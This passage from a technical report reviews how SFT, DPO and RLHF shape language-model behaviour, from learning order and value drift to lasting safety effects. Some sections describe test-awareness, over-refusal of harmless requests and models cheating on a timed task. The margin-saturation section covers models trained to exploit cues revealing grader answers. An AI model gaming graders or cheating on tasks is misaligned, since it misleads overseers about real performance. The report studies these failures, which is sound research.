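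Pythia-2.8B's measured confidence rose during GRPO training. The model's predictions for the first token became steadily more concentrated, and its responses to a given prompt became more alike. When the model could pick the best of *N* responses, the GRPO-trained version's advantage over the SFT version shrank as *N* grew. Part of the improvement therefore came from more often giving good responses that the SFT model could already produce.

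Tomihari also found that the output layer, or classifier, completed its total change sooner than any other part of the network. This suggested a two-stage method, classifier-first reinforcement learning (CF-RL), which trains only the output layer for one epoch and then the whole model as usual.

The first stage barely raised the reward. The largest gain came in the next epoch, when the reward rose above that of standard training. The same happened with RLOO in place of GRPO. However, the model had by then received an extra, restricted epoch of training, so the comparison does not show that the method saves data.

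It is also unclear why the method works. The embeddings changed as much as in standard training, although preparing the output layer before SFT is thought to help by limiting such changes. The output layer's overall size stayed the same. The tokens whose lists changed most were mainly structural, such as the end-of-text marker and "Appendix", whereas in standard GRPO they were mostly ordinary content words.

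CF-RL changes how updates spread, but it cannot help with a prompt whose sampled responses all earn the same reward.

### Rare behaviours that matter

The most important behaviour for safety may be one the model rarely shows, such as contradicting a confident user or abandoning a harmful answer halfway through. To get a useful training signal for it, developers can first use SFT to make it more common, or they can create the situation that calls for it, as Peng and colleagues did with flawed reasoning.

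Rare bad behaviour is hard to remove for the same reason. Suppose a harmful response earns a reward of 0 and a harmless one earns 1. In the two-response model, cutting the harmful response from 10% to 1% takes 47 units of time. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 4,500, or 95 times as long, although both are tenfold reductions. A larger penalty would shorten these times, but in a real run the penalty takes effect only when the policy samples the harmful response. If the harmful response has a probability of one in a thousand, a run that samples eight responses to the prompt would miss it more than 99% of the time.

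## Whether RLHF and DPO prioritise the same behaviours

Most of the evidence on which preferences a model learns first comes from DPO. Im and Li extend their DPO results to RLHF because the two methods share an optimum, though they say this step needs further study. Even with the same optimum, a model could learn behaviours in a different order under each method, and the methods share an optimum only under conditions that real training often doesn't meet.

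### What a shared optimum requires

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the RLHF optimum π* also minimises the DPO loss if the labels occur in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Most datasets don't meet this condition because they have only one label per pair, so no finite margin minimises the loss on a pair.

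The data must also cover the responses that matter. Kim and colleagues prove that DPO's loss fixes only the relative probabilities of responses that appear in the dataset. If the refusal and the instructions are the only responses to the Wi-Fi prompt in the data, the loss is the same whether they together get 90% of the model's probability or 1%, as long as the ratio between them stays the same, and the rest can go to any other response. The RLHF optimum fixes the probability of every response, because the reward and the KL penalty apply to all of them.

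### Different routes to the same optimum

Im and Li's one-word task shows how far the two routes agree. Suppose reinforcement learning replaces DPO, the right answer to each statement earns Δr more than the wrong one, and the policy gives the right answer a probability of *p*. An exact policy-gradient step then changes the output layer's "Yes" list by

$$\Delta W[\text{Yes}]=\frac{\eta\,\Delta r}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_+\big[p(1-p)\,g(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_-\big[p(1-p)\,g(x)\big]\Big)$$

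where the two averages run over positive and negative statements. This calculation and the next are not from Im and Li. If *p* is the same for every statement, the update points along *b*, the same vector as in DPO, and doubling the separation again quadruples the gain. But *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when the policy is confident, even if it is confidently wrong. DPO gives the same statement its full starting weight of ½.

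The two-response policy from the analysis of reward variance shows how much this matters. The table compares how long each method takes to make the better response 90% likely, relative to the time the same method takes when that response starts at 50%. The comparison assumes that reinforcement learning has exact gradients and no KL penalty, and that every DPO label favours the better response.

| Starting chance of better response | Relative time, RL | Relative time, DPO at β = 0.1 |
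|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 77 | 5.1 |

The two methods can therefore learn the same pair of behaviours in opposite orders. Suppose one behaviour starts at 0.1% and is four times as well separated as another that starts at 50%. If the greater separation makes both methods learn sixteen times faster, DPO brings the rare behaviour to 90% in about a third of the time it needs for the common one, whereas reinforcement learning takes nearly five times as long for the rare behaviour.

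### When the optimum still favours the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that even the shared optimum depends on a hidden assumption, that the RLHF optimum makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. Let δ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The formula for π* gives

$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

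The assumption fails if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than the reward gap divided by β. In the Wi-Fi example, δ_ref is −1.4. With a reward gap of 2 and β = 2, the optimal policy has a δ of −0.4, so it refuses only 40% of the time, although 88% of annotators prefer the refusal.

In this case, the refusal rate that DPO converges to depends on the labels. If 88% of them favour the refusal, DPO also converges to 40%. If all the labels do, the loss keeps falling as the refusal becomes more likely, so the refusal rate heads towards 100%. A run that stops at a margin of 1 has a refusal rate of 29%, even though its loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31.

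Yang and colleagues state that the two objectives are equivalent if and only if the assumption holds for every pair. They compare RLHF's finite optimum with a DPO optimum at which δ goes to infinity. But that divergence comes from one-sided labels and also occurs when the assumption holds. At β = 1, for example, the RLHF-optimal policy refuses 65% of the time, while DPO with one-sided labels still pushes the refusal rate towards 100%. With proportional labels, the two methods give the same result whether or not the assumption holds.

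The condition is better understood as identifying pairs where a model can learn the preference and still favour the rejected response. The undesirable solution space, as Yang and colleagues call it, contains every policy whose δ is above δ_ref but still negative, so the RLHF optimum lies inside it whenever the assumption fails. DPO can stall there because it gives a pair less weight as the pair's margin grows, even if the model still favours the rejected response.

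They found that 45.5% of pairs violated the assumption for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average reward gap divided by β was only 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 47. At β = 0.1, that average is a reward gap of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that annotators chose the better response just 50.5% of the time. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs in which the reference policy gave the chosen response a lower total log-probability, which can happen simply because that response is longer.

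Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a positive amount from each margin inside the loss, so pairs keep a high weight for longer. To test it with a poor reference policy, they first fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO then had length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. More of DPO's training pairs also stayed in the undesirable region.

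A simpler fix, which replaced negative values of δ_ref with zero, scored 23.9% with the ordinary reference policy, while CPO scored 34.0%. Removing the negative values therefore doesn't fully explain CPO's advantage. None of these experiments included an RLHF run, so they don't show how RLHF would have behaved.

### Limited models and limited data

The shared optimum also requires a reward model that can represent the true reward and a policy that can represent π*. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when one or both of these conditions fail, measuring each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty. The comparison includes online DPO, which collects new preference pairs from the policy during training.

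| What the models can represent | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| True reward and best policy | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| True reward only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| Best policy only | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Neither, with equivalent limits | RLHF and DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with one model class more limited | Either can do better |

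RLHF has an advantage when the policy is limited because it still learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available. When the reward model is limited, RLHF carries its errors into the policy, whereas DPO learns directly from the comparisons.

Shi and colleagues think a limited policy is the more likely problem, because a policy has more to learn than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores finished responses, but a policy must also estimate how promising each unfinished response is, which depends on how the reference policy would continue it.

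In the earlier two-token example, a harmful response earns one point less than a harmless one, and the reference policy switches to a harmless response after 20% of compliant openings. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy weights a compliant opening as if it earned 0.59 points less than a refusal. If the reference policy never switched, the difference would be one point, even with the rewards for finished responses unchanged.

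With limited data, this extra complexity can make DPO less efficient. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which only *k* of *d* features affect the reward for the first token. With *n* comparisons, the reward model's squared error is at most of order √(*k* log *d*/*n*), while the squared error of DPO's implied reward is at least of order *d*/*n*. These bounds show an advantage for the reward model only when *n* is below roughly *d*²/(*k* log *d*), which, ignoring constants, is about 200,000 comparisons if ten of 4,096 features matter.

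Experiments on GPT-2-large tested the theory, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. Freezing the first half of the policy's layers favoured RLHF, and freezing most of the reward model favoured DPO. With both limited, RLHF did worse, which the paper attributes to a particularly weak reward model. These runs used online DPO, so they don't show how ordinary DPO would have compared. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implied rewards as the data became scarcer.

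These results are about the quality of the final policy, not the order in which it learns behaviours, but they give another reason why RLHF and DPO might favour different behaviours. If the reward model cannot represent a preference, that preference will be missing from RLHF's training signal, even if the policy's own embeddings separate it clearly.

### Where the responses come from

The choice of responses in the data also affects the path that training takes. Kim and colleagues analyse one DPO step, assuming for simplicity that responses do not affect one another. They find that a response becomes more likely if its actual win rate against the other responses in the data exceeds the win rate that the current policy implies. The size of the change grows with this gap and with how often the response appears in the data.

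At the start of DPO training, the implied win rate is 50% for every pair. A refusal that wins 88% of its comparisons therefore becomes more likely until its implied win rate also reaches 88%. In reinforcement learning, how much training changes a response's probability depends on how often the policy produces that response. DPO can therefore teach a response that the policy almost never gives, if the dataset contains it, but it gives no direct signal about a common response that the dataset leaves out.

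In practice, training on one response also changes the probability of others. When Kim and colleagues took a DPO step on one pair, both the chosen response and one with a similar meaning became more likely. When they trained on many pairs at once, many of the chosen responses became less likely, as in the displacement experiments.

Developers can improve the data by having the model write *K* responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. In a simple linear model, this speeds up learning when the policy is far from its target. Near the target it can slow learning, with the curvature of the loss falling to three-quarters or less of its value under ordinary sampling.

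In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, the chosen responses in UltraFeedback were replaced with the best of several that the model had written. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original data. A second round of training used responses from the improved model. The second-round model won 52.1% of comparisons with the first-round model and 58.6% with the model trained on the original data. It had also received more training, so the better responses may not account for the whole gain.

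### Raising good responses and lowering bad ones

Both methods make some responses more likely and others less likely, but these two parts of the update can have different effects over a run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated them by working backwards from the trained model. They generated responses to held-out prompts with the final checkpoint, then returned to earlier checkpoints and calculated

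$$\text{score}=\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{part}}$$

Here 𝓛_end is the loss on the final model's responses, and 𝓛_part is either the positive or the negative part of the training loss. A positive score means a small step on that part alone would bring the model closer to the final model's responses.

Researchers trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback prompts with both DPO and PPO. They also trained a larger model, Gemma4-E4B, with GRPO on a function-calling task. The table shows how each part changed the model.

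| Training and test prompts | Positive part | Negative part |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, prompts like the training data | Towards final responses | No clear push towards them |
| DPO, prompts from HH-RLHF, early | Towards | Away |
| DPO, prompts from HH-RLHF, late | Away | Towards |
| PPO, prompts from HH-RLHF, throughout | Towards | Away |
| GRPO, held-out function-calling prompts | Towards | Mostly away |

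In DPO, raising the probability of chosen responses therefore shaped behaviour on new kinds of prompt at first, and lowering the probability of rejected ones shaped it later. PPO showed no such shift. Its positive and negative parts nearly cancelled, leaving an overall score slightly below zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative part keeps the model exploring alternatives to its current most likely responses. The scores are consistent with this, but they don't show that the alternatives were better.

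A part that pushes away from the final responses can still be useful. In DPO, removing the negative part early in training or the positive part late in training lowered the win rate. PPO had no matching ablation, so the evidence that both parts help at both stages applies only to DPO.

The team then tried a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the positive part to the negative part, and versions of PPO and GRPO that vary the strength of the negative part. All beat the standard methods on the tasks tested. But each has extra settings to tune and includes the standard method as a special case, so some improvement was likely. The DPO schedule can also begin with almost no negative part, much like the early ablation that lowered the win rate, so the details of the timing evidently matter.

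This is one of the closer comparisons of the two methods, since both used the same models and prompts. However, it measures each run against that run's own final responses, and DPO learned from fixed pairs while PPO learned from a reward model's scores. It shows that similar pushes can play different roles in the two methods, but not which behaviours either method learned first.

### Effects on internal representations

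Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's embeddings make use of. If *pᵢ* is the share of the embeddings' variance along direction *i*, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

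In the Tülu-3.1 8B model, effective rank rose during SFT and DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. After 2,400 steps of this training, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts, but fewer when each had 256. The reinforcement learning had made the model better at finding answers in a few attempts but narrowed the range of solutions it tried, much as Tomihari found with GRPO.

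The opposite trends don't show that DPO and RLHF differ in general. The stages ran one after another on a single model, with different data, and the reward came from automatic checks instead of human preferences. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. Effective rank measures spread across general web text, not the distance between preferred and non-preferred examples, so it doesn't test preference distinguishability.

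### Effects on steerability

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, asked whether training a model to favour one point of view makes it harder to instruct the model to take another. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values, such as individual choice and loyalty to a group. The questions covered six such pairs of values, and the researchers trained a separate model to favour each side of each pair.

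The researchers recorded how often the model chose the trained side by default on held-out questions. They counted a question as steerable if the model would answer it from either side when instructed to. They use β to mean the optimisation pressure, so the table converts their values to the meaning of β used in this report.

| Training | Model | β | Chooses trained side by default | Steerable questions |
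|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama-3.1 | – | 50% | 88% |
| SFT | Llama-3.1 | – | 100% | 0.9% |
| RLHF | Llama-3.1 | 0.2 | 52% | Declined |
| RLHF | Llama-3.1 | 0.001 | 92% | Declined faster |
| DPO | GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | Nearly always | Above 80% |
| DPO | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | Nearly always | Below 25% |

All three methods reduced steerability, and with DPO the default answer changed well before steerability did. The SFT models regained most of their lost steerability, returning to 95%, when the researchers trained them only to recognise which answer matched which point of view. They still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions.

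The default answers fit the difference between the two optima under one-sided labels. DPO moved the default almost completely, even at β = 2. In four of the six dimensions, RLHF at β = 0.1 left the models on the side the base model already favoured, whichever side the training rewarded. When all the labels agreed, the reward models' typical reward gaps were between 0.08 and 0.50. At β = 0.1, gaps of that size multiply the odds by 2 to 150, which may not be enough to reverse a strong initial preference.

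The settings differ too much to attribute this contrast to the methods alone. The DPO and RLHF runs used different models and different ranges of β. The RLHF runs also calculated the objective exactly over the two supplied answers instead of sampling responses. This removes the difficulty of finding rare responses and leaves the probability of all other responses unconstrained, as in DPO. At β = 0.1, the trained models gave the two supplied answers only 19% of their probability on average.

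The results also depend on the measure of steerability. When the RLHF models answered in their own words, longer training made them less steerable, but a smaller β did not. On a seven-point scale where 7 means fully following the instruction, their score fell from 6.3 before training to 4.3 at β = 0.1, but only to 5.4 at β = 0.001.

### Which predictions carry over

The prediction that separation speeds learning carries over most directly to the reward model. If the reward is the dot product of a trainable list *v* and a fixed embedding *h* of the whole prompt and response, the first step from equal rewards raises the average reward gap by

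$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\bar h_w-\bar h_l\|^2$$

where the bars mark averages over the chosen and the rejected responses. Doubling this distance quadruples the gain, as in DPO. But it is a distance between complete responses inside the reward model, whereas Im and Li measured the distance between two groups of prompts inside the policy. A developer who wanted to predict what RLHF learns quickly would have to measure separation in the reward model as well.

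The policy's own embeddings matter again in the second stage of RLHF, when the policy learns from the rewards. The order of learning then also depends on reward variance and on how often the policy already shows the behaviour. This stage has no equivalent of DPO's equal starting weights. Behaviours can still help or hinder one another through shared parameters, but the priority level no longer ranks them correctly, because each behaviour's contribution also depends on its reward gap and starting probability.

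Likelihood displacement is less likely to occur in the same form in RLHF. If DPO moves probability to a response outside the dataset, the loss does not measure that change. In RLHF, the policy starts to produce the response and the reward model scores it, so training can correct the shift unless the reward model overrates the response.

Im and Li found that trained preferences are quick to reverse, but this has not been tested for RLHF. The order of learning is also untested, since none of these studies trained the same starting model with both methods and tracked the same behaviours. A direct test would do this using one set of comparisons for both methods. It would compare the runs at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, because the same β can constrain them to different degrees.

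## What supervised fine-tuning settles before preference training, and what survives it

Preference training starts from the model produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually also serves as the reference policy. Reinforcement learning begins by sampling the responses this model tends to give. If SFT has already settled how the model answers, preference training may change little. Any later training could also undo the changes it does make.

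### Tracking a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced when models acquire their positions on contested questions. They selected 550 questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. The questions cover 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. One is whether to "close the gates and stop immigration".

The researchers saved copies of each model (checkpoints) during training and sampled five responses to every question from each copy. GPT-4o estimated how likely each response was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 responses by hand, and agreement was 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 responses.

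Averaging these probabilities over the 50 questions on a topic gives the model's stance distribution, *v*. The drift magnitude for a stance *s* is the change in its share over a stage of training:

$$M_s=v_s(\text{end})-v_s(\text{start})$$

If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, its drift magnitude is +0.15. Drift time measures how soon the change happens. It is the fraction of training steps needed for a stance to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value in that stage.

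These measures are coarse. A response that opposes immigration for economic reasons counts the same as one that opposes it for cultural reasons, and "neutral" covers both a balanced discussion and a refusal to take sides.

### SFT moves stances early

The team trained base versions of Llama-3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen-3 (4 and 8 billion) for three epochs on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model generated.

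Fine-tuning the same base model on WildChat and Alpaca produced different stances. For Llama-3-3B, WildChat raised the neutral share by 0.38 on immigration and by 0.73 on abortion. On immigration, Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the support share by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's effect to its GPT-3.5 responses, which often took no position.

Most drift times for WildChat were 0.09. A run had about 6,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500, so 0.09 is roughly the position of the first checkpoint. The experiment could not record a lower value, so the stances may have settled even sooner.

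One likely reason for this speed is that neutral answers resemble one another. After training on WildChat, the models often began by stating that an AI has no personal opinions. Examples that share this opening all make the same first few tokens more likely, whatever the topic, so their gradients add up.

### Why common preference data changes stances less

The researchers next trained the SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that this stage caused little or no drift. The table shows how Llama-3-3B's neutral share changed during SFT on WildChat and then during preference training on UltraFeedback.

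| Topic | SFT | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The conclusion fits abortion well but climate change poorly. On climate change, SimPO reversed almost all of the rise in neutrality that SFT had caused, and PPO reversed about 70% of it. Under both methods, nearly all of the lost neutrality became support for climate action. SFT moved the stances further overall, but preference training sometimes made more than minor adjustments.

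Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses usually express similar values. In the preference pairs they examined, the two responses often differed only in style or tone.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 DPO training pairs contain responses on opposite sides of the immigration debate, and that the chosen response supports immigration in 22 of them and opposes it in 18. Every pair's gradient starts with a weight of ½, so if the 40 gradients are otherwise similar, most of them cancel and leave a net push worth four pairs. A preference for a warmer tone across several hundred pairs would have a far greater effect. RLHF also has little effect on stance when the reward is unrelated to it, because the covariance between the two is about zero.

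A small gap in expressed values does not guarantee that other behaviours stay the same. For example, the open model OLMo 2 became more compliant with harmful requests during DPO.

### Training on opposing answers

To test whether a wider value gap would change the result, the team built a dataset of 9,453 prompts. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it. The support-aligned version of the dataset labelled every supporting response as chosen, and the oppose-aligned version reversed the labels.

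On immigration, support-aligned DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support share by 0.53, and oppose-aligned DPO raised its oppose share by 0.46. The paper's main text reports the second figure as a rise in support, but the appendix shows that support fell by 0.06. The next table averages the appendix figures over all 11 topics for models that had SFT on WildChat. Each entry is the change in the share of the stance that the labels favoured.

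| Method | Llama-3-3B, support favoured | Llama-3-3B, opposition favoured | Qwen-3-4B, support favoured | Qwen-3-4B, opposition favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

DPO can therefore change stances substantially after SFT if the preferred and rejected responses in its training pairs express different stances. This is good evidence that DPO with UltraFeedback had little effect on stances largely because of limits in the data.

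Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already favours and only partly shifts it towards others. The Qwen-3-4B results support this, but Llama-3-3B moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. Llama-3-3B was almost entirely neutral on abortion after SFT, yet DPO raised its oppose share by 0.90.

In the DPO formula, every pair starts with the same weight, so it does not support their explanation that the gradient is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred response a high probability. A simpler explanation is that, as in RLHF, the same change in odds can raise the probability of a rare behaviour much less than that of a common one. A stance that SFT has made rare can therefore appear resistant to training even when the training signal is equally strong in both directions.

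### Why PPO barely moved

RLHF may still be able to change what SFT has settled, despite the near-zero results for PPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute those results to the KL penalty and found that a smaller β allowed somewhat more drift. But the penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 on UltraFeedback and by only 0.05 on the support-aligned data.

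The training settings may also explain the difference. DPO used a learning rate of 0.00001, twenty times that of PPO or SimPO. The synthetic dataset was also less than a sixth the size of UltraFeedback, so PPO got far fewer updates in three epochs than it got on UltraFeedback. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. The paper suggests that SimPO's target margin limited its drift, but changing that margin made little difference, so the low learning rate is a plausible cause there too.

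Sampling may also have limited PPO, which trains on responses the model generates itself. If the model answers almost every question about abortion neutrally, the reward model has few opposing responses to reward, whereas DPO's preference pairs include them.

Results for models that had SFT on Alpaca support this explanation. These models took sides more often, and oppose-aligned PPO raised their oppose share by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for DPO. However, the appendix gives identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B in this experiment, so one set is probably a copying error. If the other set is correct, PPO can overturn stances from SFT in at least one model.

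The DPO objective implies that a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference policy. The paper states the opposite, that a smaller β causes less drift because the model stays closer to the reference policy, and cites a test of several values as confirmation.

A small β could still reduce drift in a short run of plain gradient descent, because the gradient contains a factor of β. Adam's rescaling removes most of this effect. Dierking and colleagues found that, as usual, models trained with a smaller β lost more of their steerability.

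### Gemini models without reinforcement learning

The models in *Value Drifts* are small, and stances on political questions are only one kind of behaviour. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SFT also accounts for the safety behaviour of much larger models. They ran SFT on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, using Gemini's own mixture of examples. They compared the resulting models with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

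The comparison covered several kinds of behaviour:

- how often a model made the wrong choice in an alignment dilemma, and how often it seemed aware of being tested
- how often it answered harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless ones that looked harmful
- how often it cheated when asked to speed up a program, in a setting where a script it was not allowed to edit timed the result
- how often unwanted behaviours appeared in its responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users

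The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly across these tests. The team concluded that interventions during SFT can have a large effect on Gemini's safety, but warned against applying the result to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

One reader objected that the company's safety reinforcement learning might be weak, and the experiment can't rule this out. The later stages made little difference on these tests, but better rewards or prompts might have made more. The same reader suggested that the alignment test might miss the properties that reinforcement learning affects.

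Other readers asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining, and whether the SFT data included responses distilled from a model following special instructions. If some SFT examples came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning, SFT could be passing on behaviour learned in an earlier preference stage. The post does not separate these possibilities, so it is stronger evidence about where Gemini's developers can intervene than about where the behaviour originated.

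### A low loss with the old behaviour in place

DPO can also fail to remove a behaviour that SFT has made very strong, even when the preference data is clearly against it. The loss can become small while the model still gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the preferred one, a failure known as margin saturation.

Suppose SFT has taught a model to give a wrong answer whenever a certain cue appears, and the wrong answer starts 20 ahead of the right one in log-probability. The table shows the result once DPO has raised the margin to 3. By then, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05 and the pair's weight to about a tenth of its starting value.

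| β | Change in relative log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Wrong answer still ahead by 17 |
| 0.5 | 6 | Wrong answer still ahead by 14 |
| 0.1 | 30 | Right answer ahead by 10 |

At β = 1, a developer watching the loss would think training had succeeded, but the model would still give the wrong answer almost every time.

In 2026, researchers looked for this failure in models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. They used SFT to teach the models to exploit a cue in multiple-choice questions, such as code that revealed the answer a grader would accept. They then tried to remove the habit by training on similar questions with correct answers. SFT reduced it by 63% to 94%. DPO reduced it by less than 4% in eight of nine combinations of model and cue, and by 68% in the ninth.

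Margin saturation may explain some of these failures, but probably not all. DPO also failed at β = 0.01, where a margin of 0.2 would be enough to close a gap of 20. If the loss had really come close to zero at that setting, the right answer should have become more likely than the wrong one. One of the reported loss curves also falls to −7.7, which is impossible for the standard DPO loss. The runs may therefore have had other problems, such as too little training or a faulty implementation.

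PPO and GRPO often failed for a different reason. Every sampled response in the failed runs used the exploit, so the reward variance was zero. SFT had an advantage in this test because it trained directly on correct answers to the kind of question that had produced the habit. In practice, developers may not know which habit to look for or which data caused it.

These failures suggest limits in the methods, since the data did favour the right answer, but the limits do not apply everywhere. For example, at β = 0.1, DPO on full-length responses moved Llama-3-3B from neutrality to opposition on abortion. Developers can check for saturation by measuring how often the model gives the unwanted response, instead of relying on the loss or the margin.

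### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

The changes preference training makes may not last. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offered an early explanation, proposing that models have a kind of elasticity made up of resistance and rebound. Resistance is a tendency to keep the behaviour learned in pretraining. Rebound is a tendency for more heavily aligned models to return to that behaviour faster when further training pushes them towards it.

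Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Let *D₁* be a large pretraining dataset and *D₂* a small alignment dataset, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses each. If a small amount of new data is added, and *l* is its size relative to *D₂*, then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

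where Θ means equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the new data worsens the fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets jointly, weighting each by its size. Real training uses them one after another, and recent data can affect behaviour far more than its share of the total, which is why a few thousand SFT examples can noticeably change a model. The proof also assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, an assumption the paper names as its main theoretical limitation.

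To test resistance, the team saved three successive checkpoints during SFT. They trained later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target texts, so the earlier checkpoints' responses may simply have been easier to predict.

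The rebound experiments trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more examples in the first stage started the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The initial fall was also faster for larger Qwen models and for versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

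These results show that more SFT on a behaviour can make it easier to reverse, but they don't establish that pretraining causes the reversal, because the second dataset directly rewarded the opposite behaviour. Im and Li's flipped-label test suggests another cause, that training separates the internal representations of the two kinds of example, which makes a reversal easier to learn. Ji and colleagues also used SFT for the alignment stage, so their experiments did not test whether changes made by RLHF or DPO rebound in the same way. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea of elasticity from whole datasets to individual training examples.

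### How harmless training can weaken safety

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when none of the new data encourages unsafe behaviour. A model may become more likely to answer harmful requests after training on mathematics problems or conversation summaries. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

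They begin with a model that performs a safety behaviour as intended. If fine-tuning changes its weights by a small amount Δθ, the damage to that behaviour is approximately

$$\text{damage}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix, *F*, measures how sensitive the model's predictions on safety examples are to weight changes in each direction. If only a few directions matter, a random update should do almost no harm. In a model with a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, on average only a millionth of a random update's squared length lies in those directions.

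Real updates are not random, and their direction changes as training proceeds. A small example shows how an update that starts in a harmless direction can turn towards a sensitive one. Suppose *x* is an ordinary weight, *y* is a safety-sensitive one, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −*x* − *cxy*. Training increases *x* at a rate of 1 + *cy* and *y* at a rate of *cx*. At first *y* does not move, but as *x* grows it begins to pull *y* along. After a short time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about *ct*²/2. If the damage is λ*y*²/2, it equals

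$$\frac{\lambda c^2t^4}{8}$$

so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law. It requires that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, that the fine-tuning gradient initially avoids them, and that the curvature of the loss bends the path towards them. They call these requirements the Alignment Instability Condition. The distance moved in the sensitive directions, scaled by their sensitivity, is then at least

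$$\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\varepsilon t-O(t^3)$$

where γ is the strength of the bending and ε limits the initial overlap with the sensitive directions. The last term stands for errors that grow with the cube of *t*. The bound applies only to a short initial period, and it guarantees nothing until *t* exceeds about 2ε/γ.

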